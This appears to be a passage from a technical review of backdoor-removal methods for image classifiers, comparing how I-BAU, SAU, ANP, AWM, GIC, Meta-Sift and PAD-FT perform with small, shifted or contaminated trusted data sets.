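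With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reached 83.58% accuracy and an ASR of 3.42%. Accuracy and ASR were 82.21% and 6.96% with 2,500 images, 80.07% and 5.20% with 500, and 76.90% and 4.00% with 100. I-BAU removed the backdoor at every size, but accuracy fell with fewer images, ending eight points below its starting value. With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the network practically unchanged, with an ASR of 99.92%, and Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 97.80%. Neural Attention Distillation removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 36.14%.

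Zeng and colleagues also derive a limit on how badly resistance learned on the trusted images can carry over to new ones. For a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error rate on new images carrying the perturbation is at most

(error on the trusted images, counting near misses) + 2·C_θ·(χ + C)/√n + 3·√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

where C_θ bounds the size of the weights and χ the size of an image. The last term depends on nothing but n and the chosen confidence. At 95% confidence it adds about 5 percentage points with 5,000 images, 37 points with 100, and more than 100 points with 10, where the guarantee is empty. They prove a similar but more complicated bound for neural networks.

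Guarantees of this kind are usually far too pessimistic, so they also measured the gap directly. They repaired a ResNet-18 with I-BAU and compared its error on the trusted images with its error on test images, using the real trigger. The gap was 0.35 points with 5,000 trusted images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 1.67 with 500. These gaps are small, but they did not measure below 500 images, where problems appear on this architecture.

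### Two ways a small set can do harm

Few images can spoil adversarial unlearning in two different places.

One problem is that the search for an adversarial perturbation is less reliable with few clean images. A perturbation that fools the network on 5,000 varied images has to exploit a general weakness, and in a backdoored network the most general one is the trigger's shortcut. With ten images, there are many other ways to raise the error, and the search can settle on a pattern that only makes the network mistake those ten for neighbouring classes. Training against that pattern doesn't teach the network to ignore the trigger.

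Having few clean images also hurts I-BAU's retraining step. Retraining can change every weight, and a few dozen images do little to constrain most of them. The network can fit those images, with and without the perturbation, while getting worse on other inputs. Plain fine-tuning overfits in the same way, and the main effect should be lower clean accuracy.

The experiments on I-BAU alone do not separate the two. Zeng and colleagues report accuracy and ASR after the whole procedure and do not compare the perturbations found on small sets with the true triggers. The work on weight masking comes closer, because it keeps the search for a universal perturbation and restricts what the retraining may change.

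### Shared Adversarial Unlearning

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, try to improve the search without using extra images. They keep a frozen copy of the suspect model and compare it with the network under repair. If a triggered image still fools the repaired network, both networks must put it in the same wrong class, the target class. A perturbed image that fools only the repaired network, or that sends the two networks to different wrong classes, cannot be a working trigger, so training on it lowers accuracy without helping to remove the backdoor.

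Their method, SAU, therefore searches for perturbations that fool both networks and make their outputs agree. It gives each image its own perturbation, because some attacks use a different trigger for every image. The search takes five steps and changes each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. SAU then trains the network to classify clean images correctly. For each perturbed image, it trains the network to lower the probability of the wrong class that the frozen copy predicted, without requiring it to predict the correct class.

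An ablation on Tiny-ImageNet supports SAU's use of shared adversarial examples. On a BadNets network, SAU left an ASR of 0.27% and lowered accuracy from about 56% to 50.60%. When Wei and colleagues used ordinary adversarial examples instead and kept the rest, the ASR was 28.57%, and against a Blended trigger it was 69.22%. When they kept the shared examples but trained the network to classify them correctly, the backdoor disappeared but accuracy fell to 37.21%.

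The search limit matters more for SAU than for I-BAU. SAU removed the image-warping attack WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the largest pixel change averages 0.172, within the limit of 0.2. It failed against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where the largest pixel change averages 0.348, well above the limit.

All of these tests give the defender 5% of the training set, so they don't show how SAU behaves with a few dozen images. One reason for caution is that, as Zeng and colleagues note, the corresponding guarantee for per-image perturbations has an extra factor of √d in its middle term, where d is the number of input values. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. I-BAU and SAU both freeze the running averages used in batch normalisation, because a small set of perturbed images would distort them.

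### Why ANP fails at ten images

Chai and Chen designed Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) after examining where ANP fails. They trained networks with a BadNets trigger and target class 8, perturbed the neurons as ANP does, and counted how often the perturbed networks predicted each class.

With plenty of trusted images, the disturbed network classified far more images as class 8 than as any other class, as Wu and Wang had found. With ten images, its predictions spread almost evenly over the classes. The disturbance still raised the error on those ten images, but without activating the backdoor neurons, so ANP could not reliably identify which neurons to prune.

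Chai and Chen found a different weakness on small networks. The small VGG has only 448 filters, compared with 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, and pruning one through batch normalisation removes a whole channel, including anything it contributes to ordinary recognition. They could hardly find a pruning threshold on this network that gave both a low ASR and good accuracy. Even with 5,000 images, ANP reduced the network's accuracy from about 86% to 77.34% for BadNets and to 58.14% for the Trojan watermark.

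### How AWM works

AWM replaces ANP's search over neurons with a search over the input, and its one mask per neuron with one mask per weight. It chooses the masks m to solve

min over m of [ α · L(f(x; m·θ), y) + β · max over Δ, with ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ, of L(f(x + Δ; m·θ), y) + γ · ‖m‖₁ ]

The first term is the error on the trusted images. The second is the error on the same images after the worst universal perturbation Δ, whose size, summed over all pixels, may not exceed τ. The third is the sum of all the masks, which favours small ones. The masks can take any value between 0 and 1, so AWM can shrink a weight without removing it and needs no pruning threshold at the end. The original weights θ never change.

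All masks start at 1. In each round, AWM sets Δ to zero, takes ten steps that raise the error on perturbed images, and scales Δ down if it is larger than τ. It then takes ten steps that adjust the masks to lower the whole sum, and clips the masks to the range from 0 to 1. It repeats this for about 100 rounds, resetting Δ each time because the masks have changed. Implementations should follow the formula, because the paper's listing has both update signs reversed. Run as printed, the steps would adjust Δ to lower the error and the masks to raise the sum.

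Chai and Chen set α to 0.9, β to 0.1 and τ, the limit on changes to the image, to 1,000. For a CIFAR-10 image, this limit allows large changes to about 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture. The Trojan watermark measures only about 115 on the same scale. Values of τ between 50 and 1,000 worked for the four attacks they tried, and they advise choosing a small one. As τ grew, clean accuracy fell, while the ASR first dropped quickly and then levelled off or rose a little.

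AWM's results with little data suggest that the number of masks matters less than the fact that masks can only weaken existing connections. On ResNet-18, AWM fits about 11 million masks and ANP fits 4,810, so AWM should do badly with little data according to Wu and Wang's argument for ANP, which is based on the number of masks.

### From 5,000 images to 50

Chai and Chen compared ANP, I-BAU and AWM on CIFAR-10 networks with 5% of the training images poisoned. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR for BadNets. On their scale, a perfect repair has an ASR of about 10%, and they count anything below 15% as a successful repair. The last row comes from a separate test with one image per class.

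| Trusted images | ResNet-18: ANP | I-BAU | AWM | Small VGG: ANP | I-BAU | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 87.8 / 97.9 | 87.8 / 97.9 | 87.8 / 97.9 | 86.0 / 98.0 | 86.0 / 98.0 | 86.0 / 98.0 |
| 5,000 | 85.6 / 10.2 | 86.4 / 11.3 | 86.9 / 10.5 | 77.3 / 8.6 | 81.1 / 12.3 | 83.6 / 14.0 |
| 500 | 83.4 / 11.2 | 84.9 / 35.6 | 83.6 / 12.1 | 73.2 / 13.8 | 77.3 / 13.5 | 78.2 / 11.9 |
| 200 | 83.5 / 11.5 | 82.4 / 83.9 | 84.3 / 10.9 | 64.6 / 13.4 | 75.9 / 14.8 | 76.4 / 12.8 |
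| 100 | 81.5 / 11.4 | 78.8 / 97.8 | 83.6 / 11.1 | 51.2 / 15.9 | 75.5 / 33.6 | 75.7 / 10.6 |
| 50 | 81.1 / 11.2 | 73.8 / 98.9 | 80.5 / 11.4 | 49.8 / 17.7 | 68.7 / 45.2 | 73.2 / 12.2 |
| 10 | 60.4 / 32.8 | 60.2 / 97.3 | 76.5 / 9.0 | – | – | – |

I-BAU matches the other methods with 5,000 clean images but fails with far fewer. On ResNet-18, BadNets still has an ASR of 36% after I-BAU with 500 images, and 98% with 100. The other four attacks in the sweep were the Trojan square, the Trojan watermark and two nearly invisible triggers, one that changes few pixels (l0-inv) and one that makes small changes to many (l2-inv). I-BAU removed all four with 500 images, but none of the five backdoors with 200. On the small VGG, it still removed four of the five with 200 images, but none with 100.

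These results are much worse than those Zeng and colleagues reported. For the Trojan watermark on the same small VGG with 100 images, they report an ASR of 4.00%, while Chai and Chen report 30.25%. The poisoned share differed (20% against 5%), and the choice of learning rate and number of rounds may have too. Zeng and colleagues' case was also favourable. In Chai and Chen's sweep, I-BAU with 100 images worked better against the Trojan watermark than against any other attack on ResNet-18, and better than against all but one on the VGG.

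On ResNet-18 with 50 clean images, I-BAU reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 73.8% but left the backdoor in place. Plain fine-tuning can fail because it barely changes the weights, but the drop in accuracy shows that I-BAU did change them. This is the result one would expect if I-BAU had trained the network against perturbations that had little to do with the trigger.

On ResNet-18, ANP removes the BadNets backdoor with as few as 50 clean images. It does poorly against the Trojan watermark at almost every clean-set size, and the attack success rate is still 38.48% with 5,000 images. ANP also sharply reduces the VGG's accuracy.

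AWM is the most consistent of the three, but with 50 to 5,000 images it misses the 15% cut-off in 7 of 50 cases, 6 of them with the l0-inv trigger. On the VGG, that trigger still had an ASR of 20.54% after AWM with 500 images and 45.36% with 50. AWM has little advantage when there are enough images. With 5,000 images on ResNet-18, the three methods are within about two points of one another in accuracy.

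### One image per class

In the hardest test, the defender has ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, and augments them with random flips and crops. I-BAU left an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 89% for all five attacks on ResNet-18. ANP reduced the ASR to below 15% only for the Trojan square attack. AWM reduced it to between 8.66% and 10.68% for all five.

AWM lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 18 points, from about 88% to between 69.94% (l0-inv) and 78.26% (Trojan square). A defender who cannot collect more than ten images might still accept this, but the classifier could go from 12 errors in 100 to 25.

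Chai and Chen repeated the test on two compact networks, ShuffleNet V2 and MobileNet V2, with four other attacks: Blend, a clean-label attack, and single-target and all-to-all versions of WaNet. After AWM, ASR was between 2.10% and 13.38%, and accuracy had fallen by 13 to 21 points. The 2.10% ASR, for Blend on MobileNet V2, is far below what a perfect repair would give, so the masks probably pushed the network away from the target class.

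Traffic signs were much easier. On GTSRB, one image per class gives 43 images. With AWM, ResNet-18 lost 1.7 to 5.4 points of accuracy against the five single-target attacks and 11.3 points against an all-to-all attack. ANP kept more accuracy than AWM in five of the six cases, at about 97%, but it failed against the Trojan watermark, leaving an ASR of 46.52%. I-BAU removed at most one of the six backdoors and lost 10 to 29 points. GTSRB's classes differ in size, so the ASR after a perfect repair depends on the target class. AWM's ASRs of 6 or 7% against the two Trojan triggers may therefore indicate nearly complete repairs.

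### What each part of AWM contributes

AWM differs from ANP in three ways, and Chai and Chen added these changes one at a time. The table shows the resulting accuracy and ASR, averaged over the five attacks on ResNet-18.

| Method | 500 images | 100 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 83.5 / 20.3 | 79.4 / 17.7 | 60.5 / 36.5 |
| One soft mask per weight, still disturbing the weights | 83.5 / 11.9 | 80.8 / 12.4 | 66.8 / 12.4 |
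| Soft masks, searching for an input perturbation instead | 84.1 / 9.8 | 83.1 / 11.0 | 75.7 / 11.8 |
| Full AWM, with the penalty on the masks | 85.0 / 11.5 | 83.0 / 11.5 | 75.1 / 9.8 |

Chai and Chen introduced soft masks to deal with small networks, and the input search to deal with small trusted sets. The averages only partly fit that explanation. With ten images, replacing neuron masks with soft weight masks cuts the average ASR from 36.5% to 12.4%, even though ResNet-18 is not a small network and the method still perturbs weights. Adding the input search lowers the ASR very little but raises accuracy by about nine points. One possible reading is that perturbing weights on ten images finds some of the backdoor along with much that is useful, while perturbing inputs locates the backdoor more precisely.

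On the small VGG, with the l2-inv trigger and ten images, the soft masks raised accuracy from 47.08% to 70.82%. The input search raised it to 78.34%, and the penalty raised it to 80.32%.

The effect of the penalty on the masks is too small to judge from these figures. Adding it lowered accuracy in four of the five ResNet-18 attacks with ten images. In a separate ablation, Chai and Chen removed only this penalty from the full method, which should match the third row of the table. Yet for BadNets with ten images, accuracy was 66.32% in that ablation and 80.38% in the table. The two experiments probably used different random images or random starts, which can change the result by more than ten points when there are only ten images. Differences of two or three points between versions of AWM therefore mean little in the one-image-per-class setting.

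Limiting the size of the perturbation has a clearer effect. Without the limit τ, average accuracy with ten clean images fell from 75.1% to 63.6%, and the ASR rose from 9.8% to 20.6%. An unlimited search can produce perturbations far larger than an attacker would use, and the masks then have to adapt to images unlike any the network will receive.

AWM and I-BAU both search for a universal perturbation on the same number of images, but only AWM succeeds with ten. This suggests that a search on ten images can find a useful perturbation, and that much of I-BAU's trouble comes from letting every weight change freely. But the methods also differ in how they measure and limit the perturbation, how much importance they give to clean accuracy, and their use of the implicit gradient. Isolating the effect of retraining would require running AWM's perturbations with free weights, or I-BAU's with masks,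 and neither group did this.

The quality of the search for a perturbation also matters, as the experiment without a size limit shows. But the perturbation does not have to look like the trigger. WaNet warps the image and has no fixed pattern, yet AWM cut its ASR on ShuffleNet V2 from 99.22% to 7.49% with ten images. Chai and Chen suggest that the procedure removes fragile features in general, including the backdoor. This would also explain why it reduces ordinary accuracy so much.

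### ANP in different hands

Wu and Wang reported that ANP with 50 images kept 87.5% accuracy on average and left an ASR of 2.1%. In Chai and Chen's sweep, ANP with 50 images kept about 69% to 81% accuracy on ResNet-18, and its ASR never fell below 8.9%. Much of the gap disappears when the two sets of figures are compared on the same basis.

The two papers nearly agree on BadNets, the attack they share. Wu and Wang's network lost 7.1 points of accuracy, from 93.7% to 86.6%, and Chai and Chen's lost 6.7, from 87.8% to 81.1%. The ASR was 0.5% for Wu and Wang and 11.2% for Chai and Chen, but Wu and Wang leave target-class images out of the ASR. If Chai and Chen's repaired network still recognises about 81% of target-class images, its 11.2% corresponds to about 3.5% without them.

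The rest of the difference comes mainly from the attacks. Wu and Wang did not test the two Trojan triggers or the two invisible ones, and ANP does worst on some of these. For the Trojan watermark with 5,000 images, the same conversion changes an ASR of 38.5% to about 33%, which is still a failure. Wu and Wang also tested no fewer than 50 images, so their paper has no results to compare with the collapse at ten.

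Results for ANP can differ widely between studies, even when they calculate the ASR the same way and start from similar accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks that averaged about 93% accuracy before the defense. As in Wu and Wang's tests, 5% of the training images were poisoned and the ASR excluded target-class images. Wei and colleagues gave ANP 2,500 clean images, fifty times as many as Wu and Wang's smallest set. ANP lowered the ASR to 3.10% for BadNets and 2.31% for WaNet, but the ASR was still 98.00% for a Blended trigger and averaged 49.50% over seven attacks. Wu and Wang had lowered the ASR of their own Blended attack to 0.5% with 500 images.

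Several settings could account for this. The Blended pattern in these tests has a strength of 20%, which Wei and colleagues describe as very challenging for every defence. They took their clean images from the training set, while Wu and Wang used held-out images. They also used a pruning threshold of 0.4 for all attacks, after finding that it worked better than the recommended 0.2. The benchmark software they used normally picks ANP's threshold by testing many values on the test set, which a real defender could not do. On this evidence, the attack and the settings can affect ANP more than a fiftyfold change in the number of clean images.

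The figures for ANP are not fully consistent even within Chai and Chen's paper. For BadNets with ten images, ANP has 60.35% accuracy and an ASR of 32.83% in the comparison of methods, but 53.26% and 34.38% in the ablation. For the Trojan watermark with 100 images, the accuracy matches, but the ASR is 61.64% in the sweep and 31.64% in the ablation, which looks like a one-digit error. In the ablation on the small VGG, the results for ANP and full AWM at 100 images are identical to the sweep's results at 200, although ANP's accuracy in the sweep is 13 points lower at 100 images than at 200. AWM is still well ahead at ten images, but ANP's exact shortfall there is uncertain by several points.

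## Trusted data that are shifted, synthetic or contaminated

In the tests so far, the trusted images came from the same collection as the training data, and none carried a trigger. In practice, a defender may have only photographs taken in different light, synthetic images, or images selected from a training set that the attacker has tampered with.

### Five sources of trusted images

In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), Wei and colleagues varied the source of the trusted images and kept their number fixed. (Shaokui Wei, the first author, also led the work on SAU.) They tested seven repair methods against seven attacks, always with a trusted set 5% the size of the training set. They set aside 5% of the training images, poisoned 10% of the rest and trained the networks on those. The trusted images then came from one of five sources:

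- seen images, meaning clean images the network had trained on
- held-out images, from the 5% set aside
- images with altered brightness, a change that the training procedure deliberately left out
- synthetic images from image generators
- external images (for CIFAR-10 only), which are photographs from ImageNet, shrunk and selected to match CIFAR-10

The seen images were picked with perfect knowledge of which training images were poisoned, so those results are an upper limit for a defender who has to filter the training set.

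Two of the seven methods, ANP and NPD, change little of the network. NPD inserts one small trained layer that filters out the trigger. The other five retrain the weights: plain fine-tuning, Neural Attention Distillation, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), SAU and FT-SAM. FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues proposed, looks for weights that keep the network's error low even when they shift slightly.

For six of the methods, the table gives clean accuracy and ASR, in percent, after the method repairs a CIFAR-10 network that has a BadNets backdoor.

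| Method | Held-out | Altered brightness | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0 / 1.3 | 86.9 / 0.3 | 88.4 / 0.5 | 82.7 / 0.0 |
| NPD | 87.9 / 0.2 | 87.6 / 0.4 | 87.3 / 1.0 | 84.3 / 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 / 1.9 | 88.2 / 1.6 | 86.2 / 3.2 | 76.4 / 1.7 |
| FT-SAM | 90.2 / 1.2 | 89.7 / 1.6 | 87.8 / 0.8 | 79.7 / 0.8 |
| FST | 86.5 / 0.2 | 86.3 / 0.5 | 85.0 / 0.3 | 77.6 / 0.3 |
| SAU | 86.8 / 0.7 | 87.6 / 1.7 | 88.5 / 0.4 | 79.9 / 0.8 |

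Repairing with external images instead of held-out ones lowers accuracy by 12 points for fine-tuning, 10.5 for FT-SAM and 6 for ANP, but the trigger works on fewer than 2% of images after every repair. The study's abstract says that out-of-distribution data "significantly degrade the defensive performance", but against BadNets the loss is almost entirely in ordinary accuracy.

BadNets is one of the easier backdoors to remove. When Wei and colleagues ran FT-SAM with external images against five other attacks, the ASR was 10.07% for Blended, 3.32% for the low-frequency attack LF, and below 2% for the other three. They do not tabulate held-out results for those attacks, so it is unclear how much of the Blended ASR is due to the external images.

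Synthetic images did much less harm than external ones. They lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points for five of the methods, and SAU did slightly better with them than with held-out images. Yet when Wei and colleagues plotted the network's features for each set, synthetic and external images both lay furthest from the training images. Synthetic images may have done less harm than external ones because the usual generators for CIFAR-10 were trained on CIFAR-10. A defender without the training data would seldom have such a generator.

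### Which repairs lose less, and when new images help

Wei and colleagues conclude that ANP and NPD are slightly less sensitive to the choice of images because they change the network less. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight to suit the external photographs, with no training images to correct damage to features that CIFAR-10 needs, whereas ANP can only turn off existing neurons. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, by Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), also limits changes to the network when data are scarce. To avoid overfitting, it tunes neuron masks instead of weights and penalises masks that change too much.

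The table only partly supports this. With external images, NPD loses the least accuracy (3.5 points), followed by ANP (6.3), but SAU, which retrains the weights, loses only 6.9. With altered brightness, ANP loses 2.1 points, more than any other method.

Images the network has not seen can also help remove a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues had found that plain fine-tuning barely moves the weights when the network already fits the trusted images. Wei and colleagues compared seen and unseen images with the same attack, network and number of images, which makes their comparison cleaner than the earlier ones between studies. Fine-tuning on seen images worked poorly against the Blended attack, and unseen images worked better. Wei and colleagues suggest that the mismatch pushes the weights further from their starting point. But where seen images already removed the backdoor, unseen ones made the ASR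 more variable and sometimes raised it.

Seen images gave the highest clean accuracy for every method. Held-out images are a compromise between the two effects because they come from the right source but the network has not fitted them.

### Guided Input Calibration

To recover the lost accuracy, Wei and colleagues change the images before the repair begins. Their method, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), keeps the suspect model f fixed and looks for a small change ε to each trusted image x with label y that solves

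min over ε, with no pixel changed by more than 0.1, of L(f(x + ε), y)

The search starts from ε = 0 and takes 100 steps. It reverses the search in adversarial unlearning by making the network more confident in the correct class. The reasoning is that the network is most confident on images like its training data, so the change should bring each image closer to that data. Any repair method can then use the adjusted images.

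GIC raised accuracy for all six methods and all four sources in the table. With external images, the gains ranged from 1.7 points for NPD to 8.6 for fine-tuning. These gains recovered between about half and three quarters of the accuracy each method had lost. Even held-out images gave gains of 0.1 to 1.1 points. The ASR rose slightly in 15 of the 24 cases but never exceeded 1.8%. Wei and colleagues suggest that images closer to the training data move the weights less from the backdoored starting point.

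They also tried GIC with FT-SAM on other datasets. The table shows clean accuracy without and with GIC.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, external images | GTSRB, synthetic images | Tiny-ImageNet, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79.7 → 87.0 | 90.1 → 96.6 | 15.4 → 39.6 |
| Blended | 80.5 → 88.7 | 88.4 → 92.0 | 18.6 → 43.1 |
| Input-aware | 85.1 → 90.5 | 93.4 → 96.0 | 22.0 → 45.0 |

The ASR stayed below 2% except for Blended on CIFAR-10, where it was about 10% with or without GIC. GIC improved accuracy most on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy was very low without it. Even so, the repaired networks are well below the roughly 56% accuracy at which backdoored Tiny-ImageNet networks start in other studies.

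Adding something like the trigger to an image is a quick way to raise a backdoored network's confidence in the target class. If GIC did this to target-class images, training on them would strengthen the backdoor. GIC limits pixel changes to prevent this, and Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images do not look like poisoned ones. The low ASRs after repair are consistent with that.

They also offer a theorem to explain why GIC works. It concerns a network with two classes, whose last layer multiplies a feature vector by weights W and turns the result into a probability p. Let a be the features of an adjusted image, b the features of a training image that receives the same p, and M the greatest length that a feature vector can have. The bound takes three lines:

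1. Equal probabilities mean W·a = W·b = z, where z = log(p / (1 − p)). So W·(a + b) = 2z, and the length ‖a + b‖ is at least 2|z| / ‖W‖.
2. For any two vectors, ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖² − ‖a + b‖².
3. Neither vector is longer than M, so ‖a − b‖² ≤ 4M² − 4z² / ‖W‖².

Two vectors of length at most M are at most 2M apart, so the bound is useful only when the second term is large. The largest possible |z| is M‖W‖. If an image reaches a fraction r of that maximum, the bound becomes ‖a − b‖ ≤ 2M√(1 − r²). This limit is 87% of 2M at r = 0.5 and 44% at r = 0.9.

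High probabilities do not guarantee a high r. Suppose the largest possible z is 10, which corresponds to a probability of 99.995%. An image that the network classifies with 99% confidence has a z of 4.6, and the bound still allows a distance 89% as large as the greatest one. The proof uses only the probability of b, so b could be a triggered image. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the adjusted images to resemble clean training images. The accuracy gains are better evidence, as is a plot in which the features of the external images move close to those of seen images after GIC.

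### A few poisoned images in the trusted set

Shifted images mostly reduce accuracy, but poisoned ones can leave the backdoor in place. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) added poisoned samples to the trusted sets of five defences: I-BAU, from earlier work also led by Yi Zeng; Neural Cleanse; a detector that looks for poisoned images by their frequency content; MNTD, which judges whether a network has a backdoor; and MW-Net, which trains on data with wrong labels.

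| Defence | Trusted set | Measure | Result with a clean set | Poisoned or mislabelled samples added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 handwritten digits | AUC (50% is guessing) | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 GTSRB images | ASR | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 GTSRB images | ASR | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
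| MW-Net | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Clean accuracy | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

Before either repair, the GTSRB network had an ASR of 97.43%, so eight bad images in a thousand were enough to undo most of I-BAU's effect. According to the paper's summary, defences fail with less than 1% contamination, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, repeat this claim for all five defences. In the table, however, only I-BAU fails below 1%. The detector and MNTD fail at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse fails at 3%, and MW-Net loses nine points of accuracy at 20%.

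A poisoned image harms a repair because it carries the attacker's label. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse train the network to resist a reconstructed trigger, while a poisoned image trains it to predict the target class when the real trigger is present. Zeng and colleagues attribute I-BAU's greater sensitivity to the fact that it adds its reconstructed trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so the poisoned images outweigh them more easily. The size of the errors may also contribute, because once the repair starts to weaken the backdoor, the network's predictions on poisoned images no longer match the attacker's labels, and these few large errors can dominate the training.

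The experiment does not cover pruning. ANP would probably perform worse too, because removing the backdoor neurons would raise the error on poisoned images, and the first term of its formula penalizes that error.

Checking images by hand does not reliably prevent contamination. Zeng and colleagues built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 poisoned by a different attack, and had three professional annotators inspect each set. For attacks that change both the picture and the label, the annotators missed 10.8% of the poisoned images and rejected about 9% of the clean ones. At those rates, about 1.3% of the approved images are poisoned (11 of every 830), more than the share that defeated I-BAU. For attacks that leave the label correct, the annotators missed over 86%, close to the 90% or so that random guessing would miss. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people might do better with larger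 ones.

Five automatic criteria were no more dependable. Each ranks images by how unusual they look, for example by their distance from the class average, and keeps the most ordinary ones. Several did worse than random selection on at least one attack. Against the clean-label attack Narcissus, one criterion chose only poisoned images for the target class's share of the trusted set.

### How Meta-Sift finds clean images

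Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on a mismatch between clean and poisoned data. A network trained only on clean images makes large errors on poisoned ones, because it sees a cat with a strange square and the label says "ship". Meta-Sift therefore splits the dataset so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Every image z_i, with its label, gets a weight v_i between 0 and 1, and the method looks for the weights that solve

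max over v of Σ (1 − v_i) · L(θ*, z_i), where θ* minimises Σ v_i · L(θ, z_i)

A weight near 1 puts an image in the training part, and a weight near 0 in the test part. The formula alone would also allow the opposite split, with the poisoned images in the training part. Meta-Sift rules this out by assuming that clean images are the majority in each class. It starts with all weights at 1 and stops early, so most images stay in the training part.

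Solving this exactly would mean training a network for every possible split. Meta-Sift instead uses a small second network of 100 nodes to turn each image's error into a weight. It trains the classifier for one pass over the whole dataset, then updates the classifier and the weighting network in turn during a second pass. It repeats this five times with different random seeds. Each pair of networks scores a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. Meta-Sift averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring images of each class.

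Meta-Sift takes about eight minutes on CIFAR-10. For each of twelve attacks, it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, when 1% to 40% of the images in the attacked classes were poisoned. It did the same on GTSRB, a set of celebrity faces and subsets of ImageNet. The largest clean subset for a BadNets attack had 1,550 images with one pair of networks and 5,170 with five pairs, but only 280 without random alterations. On GTSRB, the selected sets remained nearly clean up to about 2,000 images for the hardest attacks.

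The images that Meta-Sift selects from poisoned data work well for removing backdoors. When I-BAU used 1,000 images picked at random from the poisoned GTSRB data, the ASR was still at least 93% for five attacks. With 1,000 images picked by Meta-Sift, the ASR was between 4.5% and 10.7%, slightly lower on average than with a randomly chosen clean set. Zeng and colleagues guess that this is because the selected images are more typical of their classes. They report only the ASR for these repairs, so we can't tell whether clean accuracy fell.

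Images that Meta-Sift picks from the training set are also seen images. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that they would preserve accuracy well, but that plain fine-tuning on them might not remove a Blended backdoor because the model was already trained on them. A defender who uses them may need a method such as I-BAU, which searches for the trigger itself.

### When poisoned images are the majority of a class

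Meta-Sift fails once half the images in a class are poisoned. For a BadNets attack at that level, about 27 in 1,000 of the images it selected were poisoned, 54% as many as in a random selection. Zeng and colleagues consider such an attack impractical, noting that poisoning half of the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the model CLIP would mean changing 200 million of them.

The assumption applies to each class, though, so an attacker with one target class can violate it by poisoning far less than half of the dataset. With c equal classes, poisoning 1/c of the dataset gives the target class about as many poisoned images as clean ones. That is 10% on CIFAR-10, the rate Wei and colleagues use for all their attacks, and 1% on a dataset with 100 classes. However, a class twice the size of the others would be easy to notice in a balanced dataset.

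Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who know the method and disguise their images with extra noise. The 1,000 images Meta-Sift selected stayed clean. The noise cut the ASR of the Narcissus attack from 100% to below 10%, so that test provides little evidence. The BadNets backdoor still worked about 90% of the time with the noise, and Meta-Sift excluded its images as well.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that a defender who wants to use Meta-Sift to find all the poisoned images must know how many there are or guess a cut-off. Picking a small clean set requires much less information, and *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this difference.

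One method picks out clean images for a user who takes a pretrained network that may have a backdoor, adds a few new layers, and trains only those on data that may also be poisoned. It keeps images that lie in the largest cluster of their class at every layer examined and whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. When it selected 1% of each class, all the selected images were clean in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate. Most of the exceptions came from a dataset of house numbers in which stray digits appear at the edges of the pictures. The method also assumes that most images in a class are clean, and it was tested with up to 30% poisoned.

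### PAD-FT chooses its own trusted images

*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) combines data selection with model repair. The defender needs the suspect model and its poisoned training set, but no separate clean data. PAD-FT runs every training image through the suspect model and keeps the images in each class on which the model's error is lowest, 2,500 in total by default.

PAD-FT then repairs the network in two steps. It first caps the activations in each layer, because triggers tend to produce unusually large ones, and sets the caps as low as it can while keeping the network's outputs on the selected images close to what they were before. It then fine-tunes only the last layer on those images, with an extra term that rewards the network for giving the same answer to an image and an altered copy of it.

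The table gives clean accuracy and ASR for networks with 10% of their training images poisoned.

| Dataset and attack | Before repair | Limits only | Limits and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.8 / 93.8 | 83.3 / 28.1 | 85.3 / 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 93.7 / 99.8 | 83.0 / 28.5 | 83.4 / 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 90.6 / 96.9 | 84.8 / 20.2 | 86.9 / 8.9 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 67.2 / 86.0 | 62.0 / 0.2 | 57.0 / 0.1 |
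| CIFAR-100, Blended | 69.4 / 99.4 | 62.9 / 0.4 | 50.6 / 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 71.1 / 100.0 | 62.4 / 0.7 | 54.9 / 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the full method lowers the ASR to between 6.6% and 8.9% and loses 4 to 10 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, 2,500 images provide only 25 per class. There the activation limits alone remove the backdoor, and fine-tuning then lowers accuracy by another 5 to 12 points. A defender without the trigger could not tell that fine-tuning was unnecessary.

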